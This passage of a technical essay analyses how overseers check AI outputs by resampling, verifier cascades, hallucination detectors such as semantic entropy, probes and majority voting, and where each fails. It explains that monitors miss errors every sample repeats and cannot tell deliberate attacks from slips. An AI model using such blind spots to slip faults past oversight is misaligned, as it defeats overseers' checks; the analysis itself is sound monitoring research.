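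Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out an intermediate case. Half of the answers are wrong, a check misses 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. The first check catches 70% of the wrong answers, but the fifth catches only about a quarter of those that reach it, because wrong answers that pass four checks tend to be the kind these checks usually miss. Han concludes that adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another of the same kind.

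Replacement can still work well for mistakes that are rare and easy to catch. In the arithmetic chains, GPT-6 Astra got about 5% of steps wrong, and without checking, only 51 of 100 sixteen-step chains in one set came out right. In another set of 100, checking every four steps and making a fresh attempt at any stretch that failed the check left one failure. This took the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. But the check used a program that combined each four-step stretch into a single calculation, and few research tasks allow that.

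### Whether enough draws will always find a good output

Someone might reply that drawing enough samples will overcome recurrent failure, since a model that can produce a good output at all will eventually do so. Brown and colleagues note that, mathematically, any model that assigns some probability to every possible sequence will solve every problem if given unlimited samples.

Drawing a replacement can only help if *p*, the probability of a bad draw, is below 1. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but top-*k* and top-*p* sampling do, and they can rule out the good output. Even when *p* is below 1, it may be too close to 1 for resampling to help in practice. With a perfect check, the average number of draws needed is 1/(1−*p*), which is 20 at *p* = 0.95 and 1,000 at *p* = 0.999. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per competitive programming problem from models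 in Pythia, an older open family, and none of the models solved any of the problems.

The argument also depends on a check that can recognise a good output. On the harder mathematics problems, samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included at least one right answer 82.9% of the time with 100 samples and 98.4% of the time with 10,000. Over the same range, the automatic methods that Brown and colleagues tried for choosing one answer hardly improved, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4%. On the wrong-test task, a draw is four times as likely to be a wrong output that passes as a right one that passes, so the search stops at a wrong analysis four times out of five, and allowing more draws does not change this.

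Redrawing until an answer passes a check is sound when the check accepts only correct work. The proof checker Lean comes close to this for formal mathematics, and with enough attempts Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more formal problems than GPT-4o did in a single attempt. The hard proof from the previous section, which fails at a different step nearly every time, is therefore a good candidate for many redraws if someone has stated the theorem in Lean. The choice of statistical test is a much poorer candidate, because no comparable program can decide whether a test suits the data.

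### What repeated flags reveal

Even when no replacement helps, an overseer can use the flags to judge whether a task is hard, but loses that information by discarding each flagged sample and starting afresh. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a check with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 flags 8.75% of samples on an easy task and 76% on a hard one. Before any samples are drawn, a randomly chosen task has a 5% chance of being hard. That chance rises to 31% after one flag, 80% after two in a row and 97% after three. Only about one easy task in 1,500 produces three flags in a row, so an overseer who sees three could reasonably stop drawing and give the task to a person or a different model.

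A run of flags may come from a faulty check rather than a hard task, and redrawing can't fix that either. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write programs to check other AI agents' work, found that between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task, right or wrong. In one batch of 222 checking programs, about a third rejected everything.

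Checks written by people fail in this way too. Brown and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 122 competitive programming problems through the official tests, and solutions listed as correct failed on 35 of the problems. In another benchmark, 11.3% of problems had tests whose results for the same program changed between runs. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked correct at least once on all but one of the 128 grade-school problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong.

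False alarms that recur like this violate the assumption that *f* is the same on every task, and change how to interpret a long run of flags. Suppose 1% of tasks have a check that rejects everything. After three flags in a row, a hard task is still the most likely explanation, but after ten, a broken check is about three times as likely. If there is an output known to be correct, running the check on it would quickly show whether the check is broken.

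The absence of flags is much weaker evidence. If the check never catches the wrong statistical test, its only flags on that task are false alarms, and three flags in a row would be rarer than on an easy task. The overseer would see analysis after analysis pass at the first attempt, just as on a task the model nearly always gets right.

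## What comparing an output with fresh samples can detect

The overseer only has to notice that the first output differs from fresh ones, which doesn't require a check that can recognise a bad statistical test. The method therefore seems well suited to faults that nobody thought to test for, although the overseer can infer less from a difference than one might expect.

Suppose the first analysis has some feature, such as a missing row, and none of ten fresh samples has it. If the feature appears in a fraction *q* of the model's samples, the probability of this result is

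$$(1-q)^{10}$$

If the model produces a feature at rate *q*, the probability that none of ten fresh samples has it is 0.60 for *q* = 0.05, about 0.001 for *q* = 0.5, and one in ten billion for *q* = 0.9. If none of the ten has the feature, the overseer can therefore be fairly sure that the model doesn't often produce it, since any rate above 26% would give this result less than 5% of the time. Ten samples are much worse at separating rare features from very rare ones. At *q* = 0.01 the probability is 0.90, about one and a half times the probability at *q* = 0.05.

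Nothing in the formula depends on whether the feature is a mistake. A blunder and an improvement with the same *q* are equally likely to be missing from the fresh samples. Here are three possible first samples from the data analysis:

| First sample | Share of samples like it | Chance that none of ten fresh samples matches it | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a row | 5% | 60% | No |
| Uses the wrong statistical test | 95% | 1 in 10 trillion | No |
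| Uses a suitable test | 5% | 60% | Yes |

The rare analysis with a suitable test is exactly as likely to have no match among the ten fresh samples as the one with the dropped row, while an analysis with the wrong test almost always has a match. Suppose an overseer replaces any first sample that has no match. If the dropped row is the only possible fault, the error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%. If the choice of test is the only possible fault, the error rate rises from 95% to 97.8%, because the overseer discards good analyses and nearly always replaces them with bad ones. In the previous section's terms, comparison has *d* = 0.60 and *f* close to zero on the first task, and *d* close to zero and *f* = 0.60 on the second.

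To infer that an unusual output is wrong, the overseer has to know how often the model is right on this kind of task. Suppose there were only one right approach and one wrong one, and the model took the wrong one with probability *p*. The less common approach would be the wrong one if *p* was below a half and the right one if *p* was above a half. But an overseer who already knew whether *p* was above or below a half would have much less need to compare the output with fresh samples.

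Another problem is that long outputs nearly always contain something unusual. Suppose a report involves 100 small independent choices, and at each one the model has a 5% chance of doing something unusual. An average report then has five unusual features, and about three of them will appear in none of ten fresh samples. Around 95% of reports will have at least one such feature, so somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

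### Subtracting what the samples have in common

An overseer can also compare numbers instead of features. Suppose another model reads each output and gives it a suspicion score. The score of sample *i* on a task can be written as

$$S_i = A + B_i$$

where *A* is the average score over all the samples the model could produce for that task, and $B_i$ is the amount by which this sample differs from that average. Subtracting the average score of *n* fresh samples from the first sample's score gives

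$$S_1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n+1} S_i = B_1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n+1} B_i$$

The comparison removes the common part *A*, which is useful because much of *A* is harmless. For example, a task that involves deleting old files or handling passwords may get a high score every time, however well the model does it.

Subtracting the average score of fresh samples on the same task can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that scores for harmless work have a standard deviation of 3 between tasks and 1 between samples on the same task, both normally distributed, and that a rare fault adds 4 points. An alarm set 4 points above the average catches half of the faulty samples with or without this subtraction. With raw scores, it also goes off for about 1 in 10 harmless outputs. Subtracting the score of a single fresh sample reduces this to about 1 in 430, and subtracting the average of ten reduces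 it to about 1 in 15,000.

Subtracting *A* also removes part of the score from any systematic error. If a fault adds *h* points and appears in a fraction *q* of samples, it raises the task's average by *qh*, so a sample with the fault gains only (1−*q*)*h* relative to that average. Subtraction leaves 95% of the extra score from the dropped row but only 5% of that from the wrong test. If the scoring model had scored the wrong test as a problem, the raw score would have been a useful warning, and subtraction would have removed nearly all of it.

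Unlike a simple check for differences, a score of this kind can avoid flagging the rare analysis that uses a suitable test. That analysis scores 0.95*h* below the average, so an alarm that responds only to high scores won't go off. This works only if the scoring model rates the usual test as worse. If it only measures how unusual an output is, the good analysis will still look suspicious.

The overseer can use the average as well as the difference. A high difference suggests something peculiar to this sample, while a high average suggests something about the task or how the model always does it. A harmless task that looks odd and an error in every sample can both produce a high average, so someone would have to look at the work to tell them apart.

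### An honest slip looks like misconduct

A random slip and a deliberate attack can be equally rare across samples. If each appears in 5% of samples, each has a 60% chance of being missing from ten fresh ones, so its absence is no evidence for one over the other.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs contain an accidental error and 5 contain a deliberate attack, and that every error and attack has that 5% rate. Comparison flags about 300 of the errors and 3 of the attacks. The flagged outputs are much more likely to be faulty than the rest, but errors still outnumber attacks among them by 100 to 1, as they did before the comparison.

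A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect or replace an output, but not to conclude that the model meant harm. "Incrimination" is too strong a word for what the comparison provides. Evidence about intent has to come from elsewhere, such as signs in the transcript that the model hid the fault, or faults on many tasks that favour the same outcome. A fault that appears in every sample could still be intentional, because its recurrence shows only that the model produces it reliably.

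### Finding false statements by sampling

Researchers have tested this comparison most thoroughly on false statements of fact, usually called *hallucinations*. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model's samples will mostly agree about subjects its training covered well and contradict one another about subjects it covered poorly.

SelfCheckGPT tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by GPT-3, then a leading model. For each passage, GPT-3 generated 20 more at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, ChatGPT compared a sentence from the original with each of the 20 new passages and judged whether the passage supported the sentence. A yes counted as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score was the average over the 20 passages. If only three of the 20 supported it, the score would be 0.85.

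Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over different thresholds, about 93% of the sentences that the best version of SelfCheckGPT flagged were inaccurate, compared with 88% for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

A much cruder version still reached 86%. It looks in each sentence for the word that occurs least often across the samples, which is close to the missing-feature test at the start of this section. It works on these passages because GPT-3's false details, such as a person's birthplace, often changed from one sample to the next.

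Manakul and colleagues also compared the passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with fresh samples. The correlation between the scores and human judgments of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A genuine reference doesn't share the model's mistakes, but none exists for most research tasks.

The following year, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a more general method in *Nature*. It has three steps:

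1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c*, and calculate the *semantic entropy*:

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

The simplest estimate of *P*(*c*) is the fraction of the ten answers that fall in the group. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the answer may be wrong.

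The grouping can fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

The researchers measured each detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

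Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, given identical instructions, one model sometimes named the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They excluded from this category errors that a model has learned from bad data and systematic failures of reasoning, and wrote that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Their test questions included such errors anyway, so they regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also took the good result as a sign that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the total. However, they tested models from 2023, and mostly on answers a sentence long.

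Longer texts needed more work. Two biographies of the same person may differ because one covers family and the other covers career, and that difference isn't evidence about whether either is true. So the researchers split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and drew three new answers to each question. Comparing two research reports would raise the same difficulty. It would probably be better to check which statistical test each report used and how many rows it kept than to compare the reports as a whole.

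### Errors on which every sample agrees

*Too Consistent to Detect* tested how these methods perform when a model repeats its mistake. In that paper, an error counts as self-consistent only if all 15 random samples repeat it, and as inconsistent otherwise. The researchers drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than the temperature of 1 used in the two earlier studies.

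The experiments used two question sets, SciQ on school science and TriviaQA on general knowledge. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each combination of model and question set had two tests, one in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and one in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. Both tests had the same number of right and wrong answers, so a difference in the scores would come from the kind of error.

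They compared semantic entropy with three other types of detector. One uses the probability that the model gave its own answer. Another prompts the model to judge whether the answer is true. The third is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, using answers they have already marked as right or wrong. The AUROC scores were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: self-consistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: inconsistent errors | All eight tests: self-consistent errors | All eight tests: inconsistent errors |
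|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, but semantic entropy's accuracy fell by far the most. Of the three methods that need no training, it was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, and it did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. The probes kept more of their accuracy because they use the model's internal state as well as its answers.

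The researchers also counted both kinds of error in nine models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors became much less common as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but comparing their outputs with fresh samples would have missed a larger share of those mistakes. Some of the self-consistent errors may be on questions where a smaller model's answers varied and a larger model repeated one wrong answer.

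Althoubi found similar evidence about reasoning by testing the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Training or settings that make a model more accurate can therefore also make its remaining errors harder to find by comparing outputs.

### How much of this follows from the definition

The score of 0.46 is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because of how the researchers selected the wrong answers. All the samples agree on a self-consistent error, so its semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Right answers can have some disagreement. Suppose the samples agree completely on 80% of right answers and vary on the other 20%. A self-consistent error ties with the first group and looks less suspicious than the second, so the AUROC is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

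On this reasoning the score could never be above 0.5, but two of the eight results are slightly higher. This may be because the detector drew its own samples, and some errors that had repeated 15 times varied a little in the new ones. Treating agreement as the warning sign instead wouldn't help much. The reversed detector would do slightly better on self-consistent errors but fail badly on all the others, and an overseer doesn't know beforehand which kind is present.

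*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tested four small models on three sets of factual questions. The researchers drew three answers to each question and kept the questions on which all three were wrong. They classed an error as repeated if most of the three answers matched, and as varying otherwise. A detector based on disagreement scored between 0.34 and 0.55 on repeated errors and between 0.80 and 0.96 on varying ones. The collapse of semantic entropy is partly built into this test, and the researchers did not treat the gap as independent evidence, because they had sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a measure of agreement.

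They therefore kept the two groups and changed the detector. The new one measured how much the full responses differed in wording or overall meaning, instead of comparing the answers. Repeated errors were still harder to find in all twelve combinations of model and question set, but the gap shrank from around 0.4 to between 0.08 and 0.29. In a stricter test on one model, they drew 18 responses per question, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained clear on two question sets but almost disappeared on the third.

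This suggests that the difficulty is real but smaller than it appears from the raw scores, and that the text around an answer holds some information that the answer doesn't. Twenty analyses could all use the same wrong test but contain noticeably different justifications for it, which might give a careful reader reason to look more closely.

Selecting right and wrong answers by the same rule also removes the built-in disadvantage. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) drew five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed, whether they were right or wrong. Semantic entropy then scored between 0.58 and 0.71, which is better than guessing. The little disagreement that remained was therefore still informative, but it would be a weak basis for accepting research.

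Stability and truth can also differ when the wording of a question changes instead of the random draw. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered. They then tested whether four detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT, gave different average scores to right and wrong answers, and to consistent and inconsistent ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, all four detectors separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none separated right answers from wrong ones at the usual 5% significance level.

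The pattern was less clear on questions drawn from Wikipedia, where the SelfCheckGPT variant separated right answers from wrong ones better than it separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones. We would expect this if the usefulness of comparing samples depends on the mix of errors. When a model mostly guesses, its unstable answers tend to be wrong, but when it has learned a common myth, the false answer may be its most stable one.

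### When one false claim leads to another

In long texts, an error can become stable partway through. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models against the web, and separated the first false claim in each run of false claims from the ones that directly followed it. The later false claims had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first ones, although there were nearly four times as many of them.

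According to Chakrabarti, the model is uncertain when it first chooses the false detail, but once that detail is in the text, every later token depends on it. The model's uncertainty falls back almost immediately, while its answers remain wrong. The misread unit from the earlier example would probably have the same effect, so comparing fresh samples of only the later calculations would be unlikely to reveal it.

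### Signals from outside the samples

If all of a model's samples agree on a mistake, a detector can use something other than their content. Liew and colleagues used the model's *gradients*, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the probability of an answer. Their method treats the model's answer as correct and calculates the gradients for the key name in it. It then adds a little random noise to the numerical form of the question and calculates them again. A large change in the gradients is taken as a warning that the answer may be wrong. The idea is that many different weights support a well-learned fact, whereas a memorised error depends on a more fragile arrangement of weights.

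On the questions with largely consistent answers, this method scored between 0.70 and 0.78, the best result in each of the six tests. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.12. It requires access to the model's weights and works only for answers that contain a name or similar item. It may also flag true facts that are rare, since the model may have memorised them in the same fragile way. It would be hard to apply to the choice of a statistical test.

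Another option is to use a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that two models often don't share the same mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This doesn't show that the two models' errors are independent, because the Llama model is much larger and may have known many of the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs in a small test that models from different companies share some of their confident errors.

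Still, the difference was large enough to use. The researchers gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight λ that worked best on separate validation questions. The second probe improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10. With probes trained and tested on SciQ, the score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones in every case.

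The score depended on the choice of second model. For SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the score to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the best result, 0.879. When the second model was the largest Qwen model, the best λ was 1, which means that the first model's own activations added nothing.

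Probes need answers that someone has already marked, which seriously limits their use in research whose results are hard to verify. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) avoids this by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is according to a second model. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second assigns "1942" a low probability, the answer may be wrong. The method needs no training or further sampling. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

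The result varied a lot between pairs of models. For OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU, OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing, while Qwen-7B's surprise scored 0.90. But for Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions with supporting text, Qwen-7B's surprise scored 0.77, below the 0.89 from Llama's own probabilities.

The method may also transfer poorly to long reports. Manakul and colleagues had tried something similar, using the open model LLaMA to calculate the probabilities of GPT-3's passages. Average token probability did little better than random flagging, which they attributed to the two models' different ways of writing. A second model can assign a sentence a low probability because the sentence is false or because the model would have phrased it differently, and in a twenty-page analysis most of the low probabilities may well come from phrasing.

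## When agreement between samples is evidence of a correct answer

Comparison treats disagreement between samples as a warning. Many developers also infer that an answer is probably right if most of a model's samples give it. This often works, and choosing the most common answer can make a model much more accurate. But agreement only shows how strongly a model favours an answer, so its value as evidence depends on how often the favoured answer is right.

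### Voting among samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Self-consistency* has three steps:

1. Give the model a few worked examples, followed by the question.
2. Draw many samples at a moderate temperature, so that the reasoning varies.
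3. Extract the final answer from each sample and take the most common one.

The researchers drew 40 samples per question and compared the most common answer with the one the model gave when it always picked the highest-scoring token. Using the most common answer raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and it scored zero with either method on a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words.

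Wang and colleagues suggested that different lines of correct reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different wrong answers, so they expected a low collision index. When the index is low, the right answer can be the most common one even if most samples are wrong.

### What the jury theorem requires

The mathematics behind voting is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury that chooses between two options by majority. If each of *n* jurors (an odd number) is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

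$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k\,p^{\,n-k}$$

As the jury grows, this probability rises towards 1 if *p* is below a half and falls towards 0 if *p* is above a half. In the second case, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

The theorem therefore has two main conditions, independence and a better-than-even chance of being right. Samples from one model on one fixed input satisfy the first, since the failure correlation described earlier comes entirely from differences between tasks. The second condition often fails. A model with an average accuracy of 80% can be wrong more often than right on some questions, and if such a question has two options, voting makes the correct answer even less likely to win.

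With more than two possible answers, the winning answer doesn't need a majority. Each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. The speed of convergence depends on the gap in probability between the two leading answers. When that gap is small, halving it requires about four times as many samples for the same reliability.

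### The same accuracy with opposite results

Here are two questions on which a model is right 40% of the time. On the first, its errors are split among four wrong answers, each with a probability of 15%. On the second, they all go to one wrong answer, with a probability of 60%. The table shows how often the right answer wins the vote, with ties broken at random:

| Samples | Four wrong answers at 15% each | One wrong answer at 60% |
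|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 71% | 25% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 2% |

Agreement is higher on the question the model gets wrong. With many samples, about 40% of the votes go to the right answer on the first question, and about 60% go to the wrong answer on the second. An overseer who trusted the answer with more agreement would trust the wrong one.

The data analysis from the first section is a more extreme example. If eleven samples voted on whether to keep the row that one in twenty samples drops, the majority would be wrong about once in 170,000 votes. A vote on the statistical test would be right only about that often, yet both votes would be close to unanimous.

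Agreement between samples is evidence of a correct answer only if the model is usually right on questions where it strongly favours one answer. No theorem guarantees this, so researchers have to measure it.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding used 265,000 samples to test whether agreement between samples is evidence of a correct answer. As an assignment, 53 people in a graduate computer science course ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

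Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right, where 0 means no relation. It was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was therefore always some evidence of a correct answer, though usually weak evidence. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME, probably because wrong answers there seldom match by chance.

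Here are the GPQA results from two of the comparisons. The last column is a calculation from the published averages, so it is approximate.

| Model and prompt | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement was that high | Right when it was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 59% | 61% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer (second comparison) | 62% | 64% | 32% |
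| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 52% | 35% |

The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement between its samples, but its high-agreement answers were right only 52% of the time. Its most common answer was right on 48% of all results, so high agreement raised the chance of a right answer by only about four points. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer right more often, but did not test this explanation.

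Chain-of-thought prompting raised mini's accuracy on both question sets and made its high-agreement answers on GPQA more trustworthy. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and hardly changed on AIME.

Many of the confident errors recurred across different people's runs. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question got a wrong answer with high agreement between samples, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these questions may be faulty, since Ding found a few that looked ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

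In the shuffled-options test described earlier, majority accuracy fell sharply for GPT-4.1 mini. It fell less for the full GPT-4.1, from 46% to 39%. The majority answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of mini's questions and 56% of GPT-4.1's. Both models also chose option D about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was, a preference that fifty samples with the options in one fixed order could not have revealed. The test covered only 48 questions, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

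A smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate overall and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance.

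On 50 GPQA questions, agreement still predicted correctness at least as well as asking the model to rate its own confidence or to judge whether its answer was true, although the differences were within the margin of error. Stopping once a consensus emerged also saved money, because it took 60% fewer samples than the full vote. The error rate was 60% with or without early stopping.

### Voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

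In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, about 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting among the samples was less likely to give the right answer than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

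These results are compatible because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards either 0 or 100%. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on six questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and 60% of the time on four others. A single sample is right 36% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy falls to zero on the six and rises to 100% on the four, so average accuracy rises to 40% even though voting lowered it on most of the questions.

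A question counts as harmed in the 56.6% figure whether its accuracy falls from 5% to 0 or by 47 points, the largest drop for Qwen, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. It mainly measures how often the model's most common answer is wrong. That matters to an overseer because more sampling on those questions produces more confidence in a mistake.

High agreement went with higher accuracy for Qwen but not for Llama. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% otherwise. At the same level of agreement, Llama's most common answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer samples agreed. Llama's overall accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weak evidence about better models.

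Bahuguna also tested a *gate*, a rule for deciding when to hold a full vote. It drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voted with all 64. The gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always holding a full vote. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised the scores to 48.6% and 44.0%, although part of that improvement comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples.

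Bahuguna doesn't explain why the gate fails, but part of the reason is its design. If six of the first eight samples agree, the full vote will usually pick the same answer, so the gate mostly returns the same answers as voting, with fewer samples. To do better than voting, it would need to detect when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement between samples doesn't provide that information.

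A second gate also used entropy, this time calculated from token probabilities and averaged over the output. It did no better, because an average over about 600 tokens mostly reflects the wording of the reasoning rather than the answer. Bahuguna then looked at the probability of the answer token. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen's chosen option was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next. The reasoning had apparently determined the answer by that point. This ratio was slightly more informative between questions, but it didn't show which of several conflicting samples on the same question was right.

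### A fixed preference explains most wrong agreement

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple explanation for why samples agree on a wrong answer, one that doesn't require any link between them. Under this explanation, the model has a fixed set of preferences on each question, and every sample is an independent draw from it.

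One simulation used the GPT-4.1 data from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* to estimate how much agreement on wrong answers independent votes would produce. For each run in which the most common answer was wrong, it used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model picked each answer. It then drew independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated votes that a wrong answer won, and compared their level of agreement with the real one. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced only 34% to 55% when it instead assumed that the model spread its errors evenly over the wrong answers.

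The researchers also drew new samples from five open models in the Qwen and Gemma families, using the same prompt every time. In these samples, fixed preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers in both question sets.

That second result nearly follows from how sampling works, because samples on one fixed input are independent. In the GPT-4.1 data, different people had written different prompts, so the model's preferences may have changed from run to run, which could explain the shortfall. A simulation that allowed for such changes more than made up the shortfall on AIME. But the two sets of models also differed in who made them and how the samples were collected, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Their method also doesn't explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

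### When the input itself causes the preference

The position of a fact in a long document can strongly bias a model towards the wrong answer. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of tasks such as summarising reports and answering questions about stories. Combining eight samples improved results by a statistically significant amount in only three of the 56 pairs of model and task set.

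In a separate experiment, the models had to say which of up to 30 documents contained the answer to a question. When the right document was near the end of a 30-document list, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of the eight relied on the first document when the answer was in the last. Drawing more samples made performance on this task worse.

For any one list of documents, position bias is better described as raising *p* above the level at which voting helps. Byerly and Khashabi instead say that it breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Most of their tasks had open-ended answers, so GPT-4o chose the best of the eight answers instead of counting votes, and its choices may have caused some of the failures. The researchers did count votes on the one set of multiple-choice questions, and none of the eight models improved significantly there.

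### A model that approves its own work

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, also use the term "self-consistency", but for agreement between what a model writes and its later review of that output, with no voting involved. They asked ten models to produce examples with a given property, such as a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is "none of the above", covering 491 concepts in all. They then asked the same model whether its output had that property, or had it solve the question.

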